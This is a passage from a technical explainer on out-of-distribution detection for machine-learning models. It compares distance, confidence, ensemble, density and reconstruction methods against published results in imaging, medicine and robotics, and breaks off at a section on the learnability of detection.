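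4. For a new input, compute D² to every class mean and use the smallest as the score.

The procedure needs class labels and enough data to estimate the covariance matrix. With 1,000 features, the matrix has about 500,000 distinct entries, and the estimate has no inverse if there are fewer examples than features. Statisticians can make it invertible by pulling it towards a simpler matrix. The procedure also assumes that each class is roughly normally distributed and that all classes have the same covariance.

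### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, checked the embeddings of each class with a statistical test and found that they were not normally distributed. They proposed this method instead:

1. Divide each training embedding by its length, so that all have length 1, and store them.
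2. Do the same to the new input's embedding, giving *z*.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from *z* to every stored embedding and sort the distances.
4. Use the *k*-th smallest as the score: r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th nearest stored embedding.

When all embeddings have length 1, Euclidean and cosine distance rank neighbours in the same order. The method doesn't need labels, but it needs the training examples, or at least their embeddings, wherever the system runs.

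Nearest-neighbour distance also flags the long, narrow vehicle. With 10,000 normally distributed training vehicles, and without the division by length, the tenth-nearest neighbour of (2, 2) is less than 0.1 away and that of (2, −2) is about 2 away. The method's advantage is clearer when the data form several clusters. If training vehicles are either short or long, a medium-length vehicle may lie at the overall mean even though no training vehicle resembles it. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) uses nearest-neighbour distance for software flaws because different types of flaw, projects and patches occupy separate regions of the embedding space.

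Choosing *k* is much like choosing the minimum count for a combination. The aerial recogniser has 40 training images of tractors, so with *k* = 50 the fiftieth neighbour of any tractor must be another kind of vehicle, and every tractor may look unfamiliar. With *k* = 1, a single mislabelled or unusual training image makes everything close to it look familiar. Sun and colleagues chose *k* = 1,000 for ImageNet, which has about 1,000 training images per class.

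### The convex hull test

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A new point *x* is in the hull of the training points x₁, …, xₙ if it is a weighted average of them, that is, if there are weights with

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = x, where every wᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights add up to 1.

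A computer can use linear programming to look for such weights without computing the hull's surface. For example, if the training points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the point (1, 1) is inside their hull, with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼. The point (3, 3) is outside, because it would need weights of ¾ on both (4, 0) and (0, 4), which add up to more than 1. A check on each feature's range would pass (3, 3), since both values are between 0 and 4. The hull's nearest point to (3, 3) is (2, 2), so its distance from the hull is √2, or about 1.4.

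The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proposed the test for "what if" questions in social science. Suppose a data set contains rich democracies and poor autocracies, and a researcher asks how a rich autocracy would fare. A statistical model will give an answer, but the question may be outside the hull of the data. King and Zeng argued that answers to questions outside the hull depend heavily on the model's assumptions, so two models that fit the data equally well can disagree. Researchers can run the test before fitting any model, because it uses only the explanatory variables.

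The test usefully separates questions inside the hull from those outside when there are only a few variables, but with hundreds it puts nearly everything outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that in more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull of the training data, and they found the same in networks' embeddings of images.

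For example, with 100 independent features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a new point typically lies about 10 units from the centre. The hull can enclose this point only if at least one training point reaches at least as far in the same direction. Along that direction, though, the training points follow a standard normal distribution, and the furthest of 10,000 reaches only about 4 units. The chance that any given training point reaches 10 is less than one in 10²³, so no realistic data set would be large enough, and the test would flag nearly every familiar input.

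Points outside the hull can still differ in their distance from it. In *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, Yousefzadeh (2023) built a hull for each class from a network's embeddings of small photographs. Assigning each test photograph to the class with the nearest hull was 94.40% accurate, compared with 94.37% for the network's own softmax scores, so hull distances identified the right class about as well as the network's output did. The test used familiar photographs, so it doesn't measure how well the distances pick out unfamiliar ones. The hull also has no holes, so it would count the medium-length vehicle between two clusters as inside.

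### The dissimilarity index

Ecologists and geographers face the problem when they extend a model from sampled sites to a whole map. Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a dissimilarity index that shows where on the map such a model applies. It combines scaled features with nearest-neighbour distance:

1. Scale every feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
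2. Multiply each feature by its importance to the model.
3. Find the Euclidean distance from the new location to the nearest training site in this weighted space.
4. Divide it by the average distance between training sites.

The index is 0 when a location matches a training site exactly, and 1 when its distance to the nearest training site equals the average distance between training sites. Meyer and Pebesma compute the index for every cell of the map and derive a cut-off from cross-validation. The cells with an index below the cut-off make up the model's area of applicability.

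Suppose a model predicts plant growth from elevation (importance 0.8) and rainfall (importance 0.2), and training sites are 1 unit apart on average. A valley that differs from its nearest training site by 1 standard deviation in elevation and 2 in rainfall has an index of √(0.8² + 0.4²), or about 0.9. A mountain that differs by 2 in elevation and 1 in rainfall has an index of √(1.6² + 0.2²), or about 1.6. Without the weights, the two locations would be equally far from their nearest sites.

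The weights reduce false alarms about features that hardly affect the prediction, but they can also hide unfamiliar inputs that the model gets wrong. If salt levels barely varied among the training sites, the model could not learn that salt matters, so salt would get an importance near zero. The index would then stay low on a salt marsh where the prediction is badly wrong.

### Memory and running time

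The memory and computation required depend on the number of training examples, the length of the embeddings and the number of classes. The table gives the figures for ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, and a network that produces an embedding of 2,048 numbers per image. The figures are based on four bytes per number and a search that compares the input with every stored embedding.

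| Method | What the system stores | Memory | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 1,000 class means and one matrix | 25 MB | 6 million |
| Nearest neighbours, all images | 1.28 million embeddings | 10.5 GB | 2.6 billion |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of images | 12,800 embeddings | 105 MB | 26 million |
| Convex hull | 1.28 million embeddings | 10.5 GB | Many passes over the stored data |

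Nearest-neighbour search can be fast in practice, although *ReMaD* (2026) rules it out for its own purposes, partly because comparing each input with stored samples can be computationally demanding for large data sets. Sun and colleagues timed a classifier at 7.0 milliseconds per image with a simple softmax score, 10.3 with nearest neighbours and 35.8 with Mahalanobis distance. The order is the reverse of the table's, so the Mahalanobis figure probably reflects how the method was programmed more than the arithmetic it requires. Yousefzadeh reports that an approximate method takes about 100 milliseconds on a graphics processor to find the nearest point of a convex hull in 1,000 dimensions.

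When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the images and reduced *k* from 1,000 to 10 to match, detection barely changed. But their test used ImageNet, whose classes are about equally large. A random 1% of the aerial recogniser's training images would probably contain no tractors, so engineers with classes of uneven size should sample each class separately.

### Which distance works best on embeddings

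Published comparisons disagree on whether Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours detects OOD images better. On a standard ImageNet network, Sun and colleagues found an average FPR@95 of 87% for Mahalanobis distance and 55% for nearest neighbours, so Mahalanobis distance let far more OOD images pass. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of OOD images, Müller and Hein found averages of 42.5% for Mahalanobis distance and 48.9% for nearest neighbours.

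Mahalanobis distance does badly on some networks partly because of the length of their embeddings. Müller and Hein found that lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, than they would if the embeddings were normally distributed. In the networks where Mahalanobis distance did badly, it largely tracked length, so short embeddings got low distances whether or not the image was familiar. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short embeddings, so the detector could accept them as familiar. On one network, it accepted at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 tests with such artificial images, which counted as failing.

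They fix this by dividing every embedding by its length before computing the means and the covariance matrix. The network that had failed 10 of the 17 tests then failed none, and the average FPR@95 across the 44 networks fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Sun and colleagues had earlier taken the same step for nearest neighbours and found that it lowered FPR@95 by 61 percentage points.

The step made results slightly worse on three of the 44 networks, two of which already had embeddings of well-behaved length. On one of those two, FPR@95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. Even the best combination of network and method failed to flag 17.7% of OOD images.

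Research from 2026 has not settled which distance measure works best. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that nearest neighbours on penultimate-layer embeddings were more accurate and faster than Mahalanobis distance for both near and far OOD inputs. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) instead recommends a Mahalanobis distance that combines several scales. It also recommends against CenterLoss, a training method that pulls each class's embeddings towards their centre, because it made detection worse. Because the rankings are so unstable, engineers need to compare the methods on their own network, with and without dividing each embedding by its length.

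### Results in medical imaging

In medicine, the hard cases are usually near OOD, such as a different disease in the same organ or a similar-looking tumour from another organ. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, tested 40 existing detectors and a new one on more than 14,700 tissue slides. The familiar slides showed the two most common types of lung cancer. All the detectors used the same embeddings, from large networks pretrained on pathology images and text.

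With one embedding per slide, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95 on five sets of breast, brain, colon and pancreatic cancers, compared with 0.78 to 0.81 for nearest neighbours. Both did worse when the system embedded small patches of each slide and then combined them. Slides with a different kind of stain should have been the easiest to detect, because they look plainly different to a person. On these slides, the patch version of Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55 and nearest neighbours had 0.43, while guessing would give 0.5.

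Other conditions within the lung were harder to detect than cancers from elsewhere. Mahalanobis distance, computed from one embedding per slide, had AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.74 on two sets of non-cancerous lung conditions and 0.80 on rare lung cancers. The new detector, ZIO, had AUROCs of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.87 on the same three groups. ZIO measures the angle between a slide's embedding and a reference point for each class. Each reference point combines one example slide with a written description of the disease.

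Much of ZIO's lead may come from measuring angles in the original embedding space. The existing detectors worked on a second network, which Kahya and colleagues had trained on top of the embeddings to tell the two lung cancers apart. That training didn't require the network to preserve differences irrelevant to that task. A version of ZIO without the written descriptions, using a single example slide per class, still beat Mahalanobis distance on four of the five sets of cancers from other organs, with an average AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97 across all five.

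Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, studied a network that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. They took 1,488 features from around each region the network marked as a tumour. They compared Mahalanobis distance with a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) that they trained on both familiar and OOD scans.

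| OOD scans | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis FPR@95 | Random forest AUROC | Random forest FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer (far) | 0.99 | 3.1% | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| Healthy pancreas (far) | 0.99 | 2.8% | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Blood clots in the lung (near) | 0.87 | 45.1% | 0.96 | 15.2% |
| Chest scans of patients without COVID-19 (near) | 0.85 | 58.5% | 0.93 | 25.5% |

Mahalanobis distance would reliably flag an abdominal scan sent to the lung software by mistake, but it missed about half of the chest scans with other conditions. The forest used the same features, so they contained information that Mahalanobis distance did not use. Only a small share of the 1,488 features helped consistently, and a distance computed from all of them includes the variation in the rest as noise.

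The forest had an advantage because it had trained on the same kind of OOD scan it was tested on. When Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan withheld each kind from training in turn, FPR@95 rose to 25.7% for blood clots and 43.2% for the chest scans without COVID-19, both still lower than with Mahalanobis distance. As few as 20 familiar and 20 OOD scans were enough for most of the benefit, so a hospital that knows which kinds of OOD scan it is likely to receive has good reason to collect a few examples of each.

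### When the model hides the difference

A distance measured inside a model can reveal an unusual input only if the model responds to what is unusual about it. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can fail in robots. A learned dynamics model takes the current camera image and a control, such as a steering command, and predicts the embedding of what comes next. A detector can then compare this prediction with those from training and reject the control if the distance is too large.

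Yu and colleagues trained such a model on simulated drives that never hit an obstacle. The drives often passed close to the obstacle, but the vehicle always steered safely there. The model therefore had little chance to learn what other steering would do near the obstacle, and its predictions hardly changed with the steering command. Given a command that would cause a crash, it predicted something close to an ordinary safe drive. The model's errors grew as Yu and colleagues moved the steering further from that in the training drives, yet the average nearest-neighbour score stayed below the threshold throughout.

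They also prove that this happens whenever the model responds too weakly to changes in its input. Suppose that each unit of change in steering moves the true outcome by at least 1 unit but the prediction by at most 0.1, and that the score rises by no more than the prediction moves. If the model is exactly right for a familiar command, a command 4 units away produces an error of at least 3.6, while the score rises by at most 0.4. If the familiar command's score is 0.5 below the threshold, the detector accepts the new command.

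Safe and dangerous commands get nearly the same score, so lowering the threshold would be a poor fix. Yu and colleagues instead add a training penalty when predictions respond too little to the control in regions with plenty of data. In the simulation, they used the detector to filter random steering commands, and the penalty raised the share of safe drives with nearest-neighbour scores from 60% to 80%. On a real robot, the share rose from 24% to 38% over 50 trials. A score based on a density model did better on the robot, with 90% safe drives without the penalty and 100% with it.

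The dangerous command also combines position and steering in a way that is rare in the training data. If the system can measure its distance from the obstacle, counting how often the two occur together would reveal this gap without relying on the model's prediction.

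## Using the model's confidence or a density model as the signal

Distance methods need training examples, or statistics computed from them, wherever the system runs. Engineers can avoid storing either by computing an unfamiliarity score from a classifier's raw class scores, known as logits. This adds almost no computation. With more computing power, they can train several classifiers, retrain one on examples of unfamiliar inputs, or fit a second model to the training inputs.

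### Softmax, maximum logit and energy

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline flags an input when its highest softmax probability is low. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so this probability depends only on the differences between them. Suppose a three-class version of the aerial recogniser gives one image the logits (4, 1, 0) and another (14, 11, 10). The top probability for the first image is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.94. It is the same for the second, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by e¹⁰.

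The maximum logit keeps this information, since it is 4 for one image and 14 for the other. So does energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement for the softmax score. For logits f₁, …, f_K, it is

E(x) = −log(e^f₁ + … + e^f_K)

The image with logits (4, 1, 0) has an energy of −4.07, and the other has an energy of −14.07. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy, so the first image is more suspicious. Energy differs from minus the maximum logit by at most log K, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for 1,000. The difference is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability.

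The logarithm of the top probability equals the maximum logit plus the energy, here 4 − 4.07 = 14 − 14.07 = −0.07. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so the two differences partly cancel in the softmax score. Liu and colleagues show this with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had nearly equal top probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

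Across six sets of OOD images, the energy score lowered the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and on texture images it fell from 0.89 to 0.85. Energy therefore helped mainly at the threshold that passes 95% of familiar images. These results are from 2020 and mostly concern images that are plainly different from the training data, which are easier to detect than near-OOD images like those of Rozumnyi and colleagues.

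Liu and colleagues also argue that energy follows the density of the training data, since training lowers the energy of the correct label. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit of an image changes its energy but not the loss. Networks often give familiar images higher logits overall, but the loss doesn't require them to.

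### Ensembles and the two parts of uncertainty

A classifier may give "truck" and "bus" 50% each because the picture is ambiguous, or because it was trained on too few pictures like it. Training several networks helps to distinguish the two cases. Valdenegro-Toro describes the usual method, in which engineers train about five networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and average their probabilities. The networks reach similar accuracy but can disagree on inputs that the training data barely cover.

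Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two. Engineers split an ensemble's uncertainty as follows:

- The total is the entropy of the averaged probabilities.
- The irreducible part, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the average of the networks' separate entropies.
- The part due to limited data, or epistemic uncertainty, is the total minus the irreducible part.

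The table applies this to four networks choosing between "truck" and "bus".

| Image | Probability of "truck" from each network | Total | Irreducible | Limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert truck half hidden by a roof | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Truck on snow at night | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The networks' averaged probabilities are identical for the two images, so a score based on them would not distinguish the truck on snow at night from the truck half hidden by a roof. The networks disagree only about the truck on snow, and more training pictures of that kind should reduce the disagreement. More pictures of half-hidden trucks would not resolve the uncertainty about the other image, because the roof would still hide part of the truck.

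Bayesian neural networks have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. They predict by averaging over all the weights that are plausible given the data. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of weights, but Monte Carlo dropout approximates it with little computation. It switches off a random selection of the network's units, runs the input through, and repeats this many times. The repeated answers can then be used in the same way as the answers of an ensemble.

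Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much ensembles help. They trained classifiers on pictures of clothing and used handwritten digits as OOD inputs. The top probability had an AUROC of 0.73 with one network, 0.84 with five, 0.85 with ten and 0.86 with twenty. In the same test on bacterial DNA, the AUROC rose from 0.63 with one network to 0.68 with five and just under 0.70 with twenty. Most of the gain came from the first five networks. These scores used the networks' averaged probabilities, so they don't measure how well disagreement alone detects OOD inputs.

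Ensembles can also be confidently wrong. When Valdenegro-Toro repeated an experiment that corrupts test images with increasing severity, the gap between the methods' confidence and their accuracy grew, though least for ensembles. All members of an ensemble learn from the same data, so if every network recognises trucks by their shadows, they may all give the same wrong answer when a truck has no shadow.

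An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much compute to train and run as one. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, another method in Valdenegro-Toro's notes, needs only one network. It uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities to estimate irreducible uncertainty. To estimate uncertainty due to limited data, it fits a normal distribution to each class's embeddings and measures the density at the new input's embedding, much as Mahalanobis distance does. Training has to limit how far each layer can stretch its input, or different inputs may end up with the same embedding.

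### Training on outliers

Engineers who can retrain the classifier can include examples it should not recognise. In outlier exposure, the training data include images from outside the task, and the loss pushes the network to give every class the same probability on them, which is 25% each for the four vehicle classes. Liu and colleagues instead set two limits on energy. Their loss penalises familiar images with energy above the lower limit and outliers with energy below the higher one, which pushes the energies of the two groups apart.

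The CIFAR-10 classifier was fine-tuned with a large collection of web images, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR-10. The average FPR@95 was 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with the energy limits, compared with 33% for energy without any outliers. Accuracy on familiar images stayed about the same.

Valdenegro-Toro advises against training on OOD data unless engineers know what to expect, because a detector that learns one kind of outlier may miss others. Liu and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their six test sets were different from the outliers used in training. But a training collection that large probably included many pictures similar to those in the test sets, so the detector may not have had to generalise very far.

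Ren and colleagues tested much narrower outliers, which they made by randomly altering familiar inputs. The table compares three ways of training an ordinary classifier on them.

| Training method | AUROC, clothing vs digits | AUROC, bacterial DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, top probability | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Equal probabilities on altered inputs | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Extra class for altered inputs | 0.88 | 0.65 |
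| Separate "familiar or altered" classifier | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The separate classifier did worse than chance on the digits, presumably because it had learned to spot random alterations, which clean digits do not contain. On DNA, where the OOD inputs came from newly discovered bacteria, none of the three methods helped much. Random alterations are a poor substitute for realistic outliers when the unfamiliar inputs closely resemble the familiar ones.

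If no real outliers are available, engineers can generate artificial ones from the familiar data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that sample outliers from sparse regions of the embedding space, and others that replace the object in a picture while keeping the background.

### Training with a reject option

A classifier with a reject option can decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.1 for declining. Declining then has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of an error exceeds 10%, so the classifier should answer only if its top probability is at least 90%. Engineers can apply this rule to a classifier that is already trained, or train a network with an extra "decline" output that carries a penalty of 0.1 per use.

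A network trained this way will learn to decline on half-hidden trucks, because labeling them leads to errors during training. It may still label the ferry from the earlier example, since no training image showed a vehicle outside the four classes. The 90% rule has the same weakness, as it would accept the image with the logits (4, 1, 0), whose top probability is 94%, however unfamiliar the image was. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the reject option as a way to manage uncertainty within the training distribution, separate from OOD detection. To cover OOD inputs as well, engineers would have to add outliers to the training data and teach the network to decline on them.

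### Density models and the likelihood paradox

A density model estimates how probability is spread over the inputs themselves. Its natural unfamiliarity score is −log p(x), where p(x) is the density at the input x. One common type, the normalizing flow, uses a reversible transformation to convert each input into a point from a standard normal distribution. It then computes the input's density from the density at that point and how much the transformation stretches space around the input.

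Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this score can fail badly. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each value in an image, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and SVHN images only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the SVHN images took about 3,300 fewer bits each, and their density was typically about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher.

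The paper appeared at a conference in 2019, and researchers now call the effect the likelihood paradox. Nalisnick and colleagues also found it in two other types of density model, and when they trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Reversing the score would not help, because the effect is not symmetric. A flow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood.

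The earlier example of a normal distribution with 1,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, shows how this can happen. Its log-density at a distance *r* from the centre is a constant minus r²/2. Samples lie about √1,000, or 31.6, from the centre, so the density at the centre is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, times the density at a typical sample. Samples rarely fall near the centre, despite its high density, because the region around it has so little volume.

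If a second source has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, its inputs lie about 15.8 from the centre, and their log-density is on average (1,000 − 250)/2 = 375 higher than that of familiar inputs. Practically every foreign input would look more familiar than every familiar one, even with a perfect density model.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an equation for this gap. If P is the familiar distribution, Q the foreign one and M the model, the average log-density of familiar inputs minus that of foreign inputs is

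D(Q‖M) − D(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

Here D measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and H is entropy, this time for continuous data. In the example, D(Q‖M) is 318 and D(P‖M) is 0, but the entropy of the foreign source is 693 lower, which gives 318 − 693 = −375. The foreign inputs fit the model badly, but they are so much less varied that the model still gives them a higher density.

Images of house numbers are also simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles. To test the explanation, Kim and Yoon added random noise to the house-number images, which raises their entropy. A little noise raised the AUROC of the likelihood score from near 0 to near 1. In practice, nobody knows in advance which images come from outside the training data and need the noise.

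### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

A typicality test flags inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, flag a batch of M inputs if

|−(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H| > ε

The test estimates H by averaging −log p over the training data and sets ε using held-out familiar batches. In the 1,000-feature example, −log p averages 1,419 for familiar inputs, with a standard deviation of about 22. The test would flag both the centre, where −log p is 919, and the second source, where it is about 1,044. But it would pass an input with one feature at 31.6 and the other 999 at zero, because that input is at the typical distance from the centre.

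With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. Images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, were much harder to detect. The test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images per batch.

Likelihood ratios address a different weakness. Ren and colleagues found that background pixels dominated the likelihood in the clothing and digit pictures, and that an image's likelihood rose with its share of black pixels (correlation 0.85). They therefore trained a second, background model on copies of the training data in which they had replaced some values at random, usually 10–20%. This destroys the shapes but keeps general features such as the amount of black. Their score is

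log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the density under the background model. A low value suggests that the input is OOD, because it fits the main model little better than the background model.

The ratio raised AUROC from 0.09 to 0.99 for clothing against digits, and from 0.10 to 0.93 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Ren and colleagues also built a more realistic test, in which the familiar data was DNA from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and the OOD data was DNA from 60 classes discovered after 2016. On this test, the ratio raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.76, which was the best result of any method they tried but still too low to rely on. They also needed a separate set of OOD inputs to choose how much random replacement to use.

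### The objection from coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that density depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. If a reversible function *f* converts *x* into new coordinates, the density p(x) is divided by |f′(x)|, the factor by which *f* stretches the space around *x*.

Suppose a pixel's brightness *x* runs from 0 to 1 with density 2x, so that bright pixels are more common than dark ones. A camera could just as well store x² or x⁴, from which anyone can recover *x*. The table gives the density of a dark pixel and a bright pixel under each choice.

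| Stored value | Density of dark pixel (x = 0.2) | Density of bright pixel (x = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 12.5 | 0.62 |

The dark pixel looks more unusual if the camera stores *x*, and the bright one looks more unusual if it stores *x*⁴. If it stores *x*², every pixel has the same density, so neither a density cut-off nor a typicality test can flag anything. Le Lan and Dinh prove that coordinates with uniform density exist for a wide range of continuous distributions, and that other coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the inputs. Better density models cannot solve this, because the problem remains even when the density is exactly right.

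Likelihood ratios avoid the objection because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. But the background model is then a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like. Distances also depend on the choice of space, as the comparison of pixels and embeddings showed. It is therefore better to choose coordinates, or a background model, that suit the task than to use raw pixels by default.

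### Where density methods stand in 2026

Kim and Yoon compared these scores on ten pairs of image collections, using the same type of flow throughout. They also used a network pretrained on ImageNet to embed each image, and measured how similar the embedding was to the closest training embedding. The table gives the AUROC for five of the pairs.

| Familiar → OOD | Likelihood | Typicality | Likelihood ratio | Embedding similarity |
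|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Clothing → digits | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Digits → clothing | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Celebrity faces → CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The likelihood ratio fixed some failures and caused others. A second version of the typicality test scored 0.93 at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers but 0.006 at telling digits from clothing. None of the three density scores is a safe choice for an engineer who does not know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

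Kim and Yoon's method adds more noise to images that are less similar to the training data, then uses a flow to compute their likelihood. It did well on all ten pairs, but similarity alone matched or beat it on nine. The method did about as well when the flow received only noise, in an amount set by the similarity, so most of the information came from the embeddings. But in an artificial test with a weak similarity signal, the flow raised AUROC from about 0.76 to about 0.8. The comparison favours similarity in one respect, because the pretrained network had learned from a large collection of other photographs.

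*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also reports that density models still do worse than dedicated discriminative models, which learn to tell classes apart. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises the earlier repairs for reducing a model's response to one or a few numbers. Its own method uses the responses of all the model's internal nodes, but it judges batches rather than single inputs. Density models may be a better choice for tables of measurements. The paradox rarely appears there, according to the title of another 2026 paper that Kim and Yoon cite.

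### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. DataEval's *Out of distribution data* describes how to use one as a detector. After training on familiar inputs, the network rebuilds each new input, and the average squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version is the unfamiliarity score. The idea is that the network learns to compress only the patterns it has seen.

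Reconstruction error can catch rare combinations of features but miss extreme inputs that follow the usual pattern. For the vehicles in the earlier example, whose lengths and widths are correlated, a very simple autoencoder could store only the average of a vehicle's scaled length and width and use it for both when rebuilding. It rebuilds the long, wide vehicle at (2, 2) perfectly. The long, narrow one at (2, −2) has an average of 0 and comes back as (0, 0), an error of 4, so the detector catches it. But the autoencoder also rebuilds an impossible vehicle at (20, 20) perfectly, so the detector misses it.

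An autoencoder may also fail to flag blank or very simple images, because they are easy to rebuild. One with too much capacity can rebuild almost anything, while one with too little makes large errors on familiar inputs. Lu and colleagues describe newer detectors that add noise to an image, have a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) restore it, and compare the result with the original. Engineers can control how much of the original survives by varying the amount of noise.

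Reconstruction also shows which parts of the input were reconstructed poorly, which a single distance or energy score does not. DataEval recommends reconstruction for local faults such as cracks, sensor noise and damaged parts. For data with distinct modes, such as day and night images, it suggests combining the reconstruction error with a density model of the compressed values.

### Access, cost and choice

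The choice of signal often depends on how much access engineers have to the model and its training data. Density models and autoencoders need neither the classifier nor class labels, so engineers can add them to a system whose internals they cannot see.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | Output probabilities | Almost none | As a baseline, or when nothing else is available |
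| Maximum logit or energy | Logits | Almost none | For a finished classifier that nobody can retrain |
| Ensemble | Training data and labels | About five times the training and running cost | When users need to know whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The network itself, with dropout layers | Many runs per input | When training several networks costs too much |
| Outlier exposure | Retraining, and a broad set of outliers | Some extra training, none in use | When likely foreign inputs are known |
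| Reject option | Output probabilities, or retraining for a learned version | Little | For ambiguous but familiar inputs |
| Density model | Familiar inputs | A second model, or a third for ratios | For tabular data, or when a good background model exists |
| Reconstruction error | Familiar inputs | A second model | For local defects that a user needs to locate |

Engineers can't compute energy or the maximum logit from a service that returns only probabilities. The log probabilities equal the logits minus an unknown constant, so logits of (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) give the same probabilities. Engineers who buy a classifier and want to use either score should therefore ask the supplier for the logits.

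## Why no score catches every unfamiliar input

Every score described so far misses some unfamiliar inputs, and which score does best depends on the network and the data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that the task itself limits what any score can detect. They also worked out the conditions the inputs must meet for a detector to succeed.

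### What a detector would have to learn

A detector learns only from familiar inputs, but in use it receives both familiar and foreign ones in unknown proportions. Fang and colleagues define a domain as a pair of distributions, one of familiar inputs and one of foreign inputs, and fix in advance the set of domains the detector must handle. In the simplest case, a detection rule's risk is the share of inputs it gets wrong. Detection is learnable for a set of domains if some training method produces rules whose risk approaches the lowest achievable as the number of familiar examples grows, at a rate that holds for every domain in the set.

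The words "every domain" make this requirement hard to meet. The aerial recogniser's engineers train its detector on drone images without knowing whether it will later receive satellite pictures of ferries or drone pictures of boats. The same trained detector has to come close to the best possible result in both cases.

### Why overlap rules out success

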